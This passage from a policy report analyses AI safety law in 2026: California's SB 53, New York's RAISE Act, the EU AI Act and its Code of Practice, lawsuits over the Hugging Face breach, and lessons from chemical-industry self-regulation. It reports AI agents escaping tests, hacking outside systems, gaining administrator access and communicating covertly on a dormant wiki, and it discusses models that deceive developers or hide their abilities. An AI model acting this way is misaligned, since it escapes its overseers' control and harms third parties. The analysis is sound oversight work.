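A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If a regulator caught one violation in four, the expected fine per violation would be at most $250,000, and a few days' lead over a rival could easily be worth more. Courts could count several violations in one episode, which would raise the total, but nobody yet knows how they will count them.

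In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the fines. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, gets broad power to write detailed rules, so it could tighten the duties without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives that state's incident reports, has no comparable power.

### SB 53's first year

On paper, SB 53's clearest gain is in when developers must publish system cards. Google and OpenAI released models without them in 2025, which would now be harder to justify. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A free public release would be hard to fit into that exception, even if the company called it experimental. The act also does not limit reports to models more powerful than earlier ones, so it covers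 a weaker model if its training used enough compute. OpenAI published its cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra when it released them, as the law requires, but it had often done the same before 2026.

The law's effect on the frameworks is less clear. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. If courts accept this division, a company can make ambitious promises in the voluntary document and limit its legal duties to the other. Most of the changes that Zhu found in companies' frameworks weakened them, but his study can't show how many were due to the law. Companies do have an obvious incentive to be vague, because once a state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks, precise commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones.

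#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about an imprecise sentence in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul promises, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

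OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's view that the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

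The test for autonomy is the weak point in this answer. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company explained the rule only in the document that accompanied the launch, too late for readers to object beforehand.

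A court would have had to decide how much weight to give a company's interpretation of its own rules, but none has taken up the question. The good-faith exception in SB 53 would not settle it, because the exception covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on the complaint has followed. The Midas Project could not itself sue for the penalty.

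#### Why the Hugging Face breach didn't count

The act's second test came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the breach did not meet the act's reporting threshold. The public learned of the breach because OpenAI disclosed it. Similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either.

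The reason lies in the definition of a *critical safety incident*, which has four branches:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

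Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The incident could therefore qualify only under the fourth branch of the definition, which requires both deception of the developer and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI failed to notice the attack, but that doesn't necessarily mean its models deceived it. Under this definition, a state can learn about a near miss only if the incident has quite specific features, even though near misses are the incidents regulators could learn from with the least harm.

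SB 1047 would have defined reportable incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not it had deceived anyone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original. Whether the breach would have met even that definition is debatable, since someone would still have had to show that the risk had increased.

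In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had already decided to monitor this kind of work, so the change would have cost it little and imposed a similar expense on its rivals, but it would still close a real gap in the law.

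Nobody outside California's state government knows how many incidents companies have reported. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. New York's equivalent requirement starts a year later.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer-protection law is much older than SB 53 and covers more kinds of statement. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably and to affect what they bought or did. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was physically hurt. The agency has used this approach against broken privacy promises for decades. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012 it settled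 charges that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then shared it, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

A safety promise is harder to litigate than a claim about a privacy setting. OpenAI's 2023 promise to give its alignment team 20% of its compute is probably specific enough, whereas a court would probably dismiss "we take safety seriously" as ordinary advertising talk. But the promise was about future conduct, and a company that sincerely makes a promise and later fails to keep it has not necessarily deceived anyone. A regulator would need evidence that OpenAI never meant to deliver the compute, or that it later falsely implied it was doing so. The regulator would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be difficult because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's alignment budget.

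State attorneys general can enforce similar laws, often with stronger remedies. California can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law without proving that a particular consumer relied on the false statement. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because each misleading communication could count as a separate violation. The unfair competition law is therefore a bigger financial threat to an AI company than SB 53.

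States began to use these laws against AI safety claims in 2026. On 1 June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its deceptive practices law, alleging that they had hidden serious risks while marketing ChatGPT aggressively. The state's attorney general called it the first case of its kind by a state, Fortune (2026) reported. The Florida Attorney General's complaint challenges OpenAI's public assurances, including LinkedIn advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Some of the evidence concerns ordinary reliability, such as a study in which chatbots made errors or misrepresented the news in around 45% of answers about world events.

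In October eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to minors. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the states modeled their suits on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta, which accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The approach suits cases about children because the safety claims appear in advertising, parents care about them, and the victims are identifiable. It is less suited to catastrophic risk, where the relevant promise may be in a technical document that few customers read.

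Public authorities have used deception law against statements about AI safety, but none of these cases is yet known to rest on the main voluntary commitments in the White House, Seoul or 2026 accord texts.

### The cases over Hugging Face

California's suit over the breach comes closest to doing so. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

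The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about how it tests its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but it removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If a court accepts the deception argument, a developer's published description of its testing could become enforceable even for models that no customer has used.

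The second claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against an activity that endangers the community. Its advantage over SB 53 is that a court can order a company to remove the danger, for example by monitoring its tests differently, whereas a fine leaves the practice in place. The title page of the complaint cites the nuisance statute and the unfair competition law but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes.

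According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Nobody had published such a count before, and this one came out because the office had the power to demand answers. The state describes attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information, and one attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.

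That power has limits too. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state considers this obstruction, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major lab had found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). His claim about other labs has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, but it would not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. The state's allegations remain unproven, and the best support for them so far is OpenAI's own technical report on the breach.

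Private plaintiffs sued first. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow had filed by the end of September. They allege that the breach violated California's computer-fraud law, and they argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying the agents acted on their own. Another state law, AB 316, supports them on that point. Since January 2026, it has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Intent may be the harder question, because laws against hacking usually require someone to have entered a system knowingly, and OpenAI says it didn't know.

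These suits don't depend on a safety promise, so a company couldn't protect itself from them by promising less.

### Federal requests without a statute

In 2026 the federal government also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict new models before a wider release. The companies could legally have refused, because no federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model, and CAISI's testing and the federal review framework are voluntary. The requests were therefore not binding rules, but they were not voluntary commitments either, because the companies did not propose them.

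Refusing might have harmed the companies considerably in other ways. The federal government buys AI services and controls exports of advanced technology. Early in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models. That dispute was about how the military could use a model, not when Anthropic could release one, but any company that received a request a few months later would have had it in mind.

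The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, might offer a more formal route. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to require developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. This binding federal duty covered only information, and it ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody has tested in court whether the act would allow the government to block a release.

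Informal requests can work quickly, which helps when officials have just learned of a dangerous ability. But they set no public standard for the next developer to follow, and a company that thinks a request is unreasonable has nothing to appeal.

### Attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order intended to take control of AI regulation away from the states, just over a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). The order threatened states with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of some federal broadband funding.

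An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with a federal law or the Constitution, and there is no federal law on frontier safety for SB 53 to conflict with. Withholding money puts pressure on a state but leaves its law in force. Congress would have to pass a law to override state rules, and it has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and supporters failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill that December.

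The incidents of 2026 did not produce a federal law to replace the states' laws either. Duball reported that at the end of September Trump still opposed federal legislation, and that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said technological change had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. Hashim and Irwin argued in October that overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become politically untenable, because voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation and political groups that favoured safety rules were outspending some of their opponents. They made this forecast shortly before an election, and Congress could still override state laws through a bill that imposes federal safety duties.

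As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 remains in force and New York's law is due to take effect on schedule. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let companies follow a federal reporting requirement instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict.

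## What has binding law changed in the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, whereas the American state laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and follow them. Companies have had to comply with the European rules since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent formal questions to dozens of companies but had announced no fines or orders to withdraw a model.

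### Duties for general-purpose models

The Act calls a model *general-purpose* if it can competently do a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into their own products. Any company that puts such a model on the European market has duties under the Act, wherever it is based. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the company must document the model for authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a reasonably detailed summary of its training content.

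Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the European rules but not the Californian ones. The European rules also have no minimum revenue. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

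Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for these models, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as follows:

- evaluate the model to find systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate those risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

New models have had to comply since August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older ones into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. During the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone. It can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and insist on access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In extreme cases, it can take a model off the market.

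The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with more than €500 million in turnover. Alphabet had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum would be around $10.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

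#### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act. The final version postponed the rules for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

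Frontier developers got no comparable delay. While the amendments were still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the postponement did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, has sole authority over the rules for these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A frontier developer therefore deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones.

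### A voluntary code for a binding duty

Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks but barely explains how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides more detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all companies that provide general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

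The Code falls between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule, because a company can refuse to sign it but must still comply with the Act or face a fine. If it signs, it can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this will bring less paperwork and more legal certainty. If it refuses, it has to convince the AI Office of its compliance in some other way.

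Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. CSET says signatories are presumed to comply, but the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could still find that a signatory's safeguards were too weak.

#### The safety and security chapter, step by step

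The chapter contains ten commitments. In rough order, a company has to do the following:

1. **Write a framework.** The company describes its risk tiers, which resemble capability thresholds, and the safeguards it would need at each. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the company confirming it. At least once a year, the company reviews whether the framework is adequate and records any failure to follow it.
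2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company looks for others and writes scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.
3. **Analyse them.** This means evaluations at least as good as the state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. After release, the company keeps monitoring. It gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't hold up publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.
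4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do. The company adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.
5. **Put safeguards in place.** Examples include filters, staged access and protection of the weights against thieves and insiders. The security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.
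6. **Report to the AI Office before release.** This Model Report explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that would stop being true. It includes the test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.
7. **Assign responsibility and keep records.** ISMS.online's *What's in the New EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises the last three commitments, which cover responsibility for risks at every level of the company, incident reports, and documentation. The people responsible must have appropriate resources, which includes staff, money and compute, but the Code gives no minimum for any of them.

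Under the fourth step, a company that concludes the risks are not acceptable must stop developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the whole assessment. This duty is close to the strongest promise in the Seoul commitments, and in both cases the company decides what level of risk is acceptable. But under the Code, it has to justify that level to a regulator that can disagree and order changes.

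The duty also lacks the explicit exception in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies that lets a company relax its safeguards when rivals are careless. A company might still argue that a risk is acceptable because competitors have already released something equally dangerous. The AI Office would then have to decide whether "acceptable" can depend on what other companies do. Outsiders don't know whether it has faced that question, because Model Reports are confidential.

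This confidentiality is the European system's main weakness compared with the state laws. California makes companies publish their frameworks. The Code requires a public summary only where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a signatory can file a full framework with the AI Office without publishing any of it.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

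Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. For example, Article 55 does not mention free access for outside evaluators or a limit on how long a company can delay their publications. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, since a company that rejects the Code has less guidance on what will satisfy the regulator.

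xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Google signed, though it warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code has had no visible consequences so far. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, and the Act requires it to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Both would hurt Meta only if the Commission investigated it closely, and no such investigation has become public. In August 2026 the Commission did not reveal which companies it had questioned, and Meta did not immediately respond to a journalist's question.

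### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission at first promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Hugging Face break-in, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, made that approach harder to defend. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the incident. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

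The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the safety questions had gone to only some of the leading developers because the Commission was already in close contact with others (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The safety questions covered protection against model theft by people or AI, access for external evaluators, and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many developers had published summaries of their training data with little detail, or none at all, although the duty to publish them had by then applied for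 a year.

A company that ignores a request gets another, and can then face a fine for failing to answer.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their models' break-ins at outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match those of the August letters, so these requests may have been the same round of questions rather than a new step.

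The requests are the clearest thing the Act has added to voluntary disclosure. Before the Commission's powers took effect, companies could choose whether to give it access to their models. OpenAI had offered access to its newest model and Anthropic had not, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Since August, the Commission has been able to require access. CMS, a law firm, describes proposed rules under which the Commission could demand source code, weights and access to a company's computing infrastructure for an evaluation. The Commission has not announced using this power on any model.

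Using it would take expert staff. In a study cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, which in July named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The office also runs a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report violations. Their reports could reveal problems that no document would show, such as the ignored warnings at OpenAI.

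#### Models withheld from Europe

In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that process both images and text, because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Several later Llama models had licences that denied European companies the right to use them. Critics often predict that strict rules will leave Europeans without access to new models, and Meta's decisions are good evidence that a large developer will leave Europe out when it dislikes the rules. They are poor evidence about the AI Act, because Meta's dispute with regulators at the time was mainly about training on users' posts under data protection law, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models were still a year away.

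No equally clear case has emerged since the AI Act's duties began, and one would be hard to spot. Companies stagger their releases for many reasons, including language support and chip shortages. In September, the Commission also declined to say which versions of the models behind the recent incidents were available in the EU.

### Costs and objections

Nobody has published a good estimate of what Article 55 costs a frontier developer, and the existing figures cover other parts of the law. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, but the Act had no rules for general-purpose models at that time.

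The Code acknowledges that assessing systemic risk takes a "significant investment of time and resources". If a company needed 50 full-time people at €300,000 each (both numbers are invented), it would spend €15 million a year. That would be about 0.03% of what Alphabet spent on R&D in 2024, but 15% of a start-up's €100 million budget. The burden therefore depends mostly on the size of the company, and the 10^25 threshold excludes most small ones because they can't afford such large training runs. For a large developer, delay could cost more than staff if it has to hold back a finished model while it completes its report.

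In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also objected. They asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main remaining duties for two years, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapped with other laws. The Commission refused, then proposed the Omnibus four months later. The companies had a reasonable case for delaying the rules on high-risk systems, because the technical standards were late. Their case was weaker for frontier models, because the Code was ready, though only three weeks before the duties began, and Mistral signed it.

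Supporters reply that the leading developers had already promised much of this work. Their safety frameworks are older than the Code, so their only extra cost is for what the Code requires beyond what they were already doing. The Code also limits duplicated effort by letting companies reuse assessments that are still valid and cover several related models in one report, and smaller companies can give less detail. The added cost should therefore be modest unless companies were doing much less than they had said.

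### South Korea and China

South Korea and China also have binding rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models (the threshold is 10^26 operations) to identify and reduce risks and to have a system for handling safety incidents. Fines reach only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, which gives the state more control over releases than the EU or California has. The assessments focus heavily on political and other prohibited content. As of July 2025, China and the EU were also the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according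 to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Reporting a serious incident: promise and law compared

Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test and break into another company's servers. The developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the European Code.

Voluntary commitments call on developers to share information about dangerous capabilities and threats. Members of the Forum have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details on how members use this agreement, and no public framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI announced one in September 2026, after outsiders had exposed several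 of its incidents.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act says the developer must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| | Voluntary promises | EU law, for a company that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | Other developers, and governments at the company's discretion | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
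| First report | No deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Follow-up | None specified | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Penalty for silence | None of its own | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

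In this example the developer would have five days to report. A company that had refused to sign, such as Meta, would have only the vaguer duty to report without undue delay. It could also dispute whether it had to report at all. The Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and doesn't list cybersecurity breaches separately.

In 2026, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required this report but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. Other lawyers dispute that the European rules applied, partly because Article 55 covers models on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on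 the hijacked German wiki*). California decided that the same break-in fell below its reporting threshold.

The second incident caused no obvious damage. For two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a dormant German-language wiki, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had found out. The Next Web, drawing on Reuters, reports that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, instead says that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

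OpenAI did not disclose the third incident. Independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. If OpenAI's account is right, the incident may not have been serious enough to report. Euractiv noted that the Act leaves the reporting threshold unclear and that OpenAI seems to interpret its duty to report narrowly. The Commission has announced no penalty for any of the three incidents.

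## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, and researchers have had decades to measure the results. The chemical industry's programme may have prevented some accidents, but it did not make its members cut pollution faster than other companies. The American nuclear industry's scheme has a much better record, but a powerful public regulator backed it from the start.

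### Responsible Care and pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership a few years later.

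Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices covering matters such as plant safety, pollution and emergency planning. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify an amount. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. AI developers have similar freedom under their safety frameworks.

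King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 American facilities between 1987 and 1996, and they made the comparison in four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how much of each a company could spill before it had to report the accident. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit.
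2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a facility with a given number of employees would normally emit.
3. They subtracted this estimate from the facility's actual emissions, so a positive score meant that it was dirtier than its peers.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's facilities and compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.

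Members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, and in the simpler models they also improved more slowly. In a stricter model, which relied mainly on companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was not significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it had not sped improvement up.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same ten years. An association that published only its members' totals could have credited the programme with the fall. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) still reports progress this way, with a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and no figure for other companies.

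King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes, and no outsider had to check the companies' reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company with a poor record could join, benefit from the label and change very little. Antitrust law also made it risky for competitors to punish one another.

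King and Lenox also compared the programme with agreements among fishermen, who have often policed themselves successfully. Overfishing damages the stock that a fisherman and his neighbours live on, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through the industry's reputation, which the company can also protect with public relations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one American chemical company did more harm to others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up a body to regulate itself. So Responsible Care seems to have protected its members' reputations even though they weren't cutting pollution any faster than their competitors.

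### Accidents and outside audits

The results for accidents are better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 member plants a year, a 69% reduction.

This estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join. To correct for this, they used the fact that air pollution law already required some companies to cut certain pollutants. Joining cost these companies little extra, and the cuts had no obvious effect on whether workers got hurt. The corrected estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. When they instead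 matched members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 29%, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

In separate work on pollution, the same economists estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16%. They think companies had stronger incentives to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. An accident leads to legal claims and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit many of the chemicals involved. If AI companies respond in the same way, their voluntary programmes will do more to reduce failures that already cost them money, such as agents that annoy customers, than to reduce harm to outsiders.

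The American association tightened the programme in 2002. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that every member had to pass an audit by an independent firm by the end of 2007. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the reforms seemed to have had a positive effect. But his evidence on pollution came from a 2005 article, published before members had finished their first compulsory audits.

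Later studies of the audits have been disappointing. In the final version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

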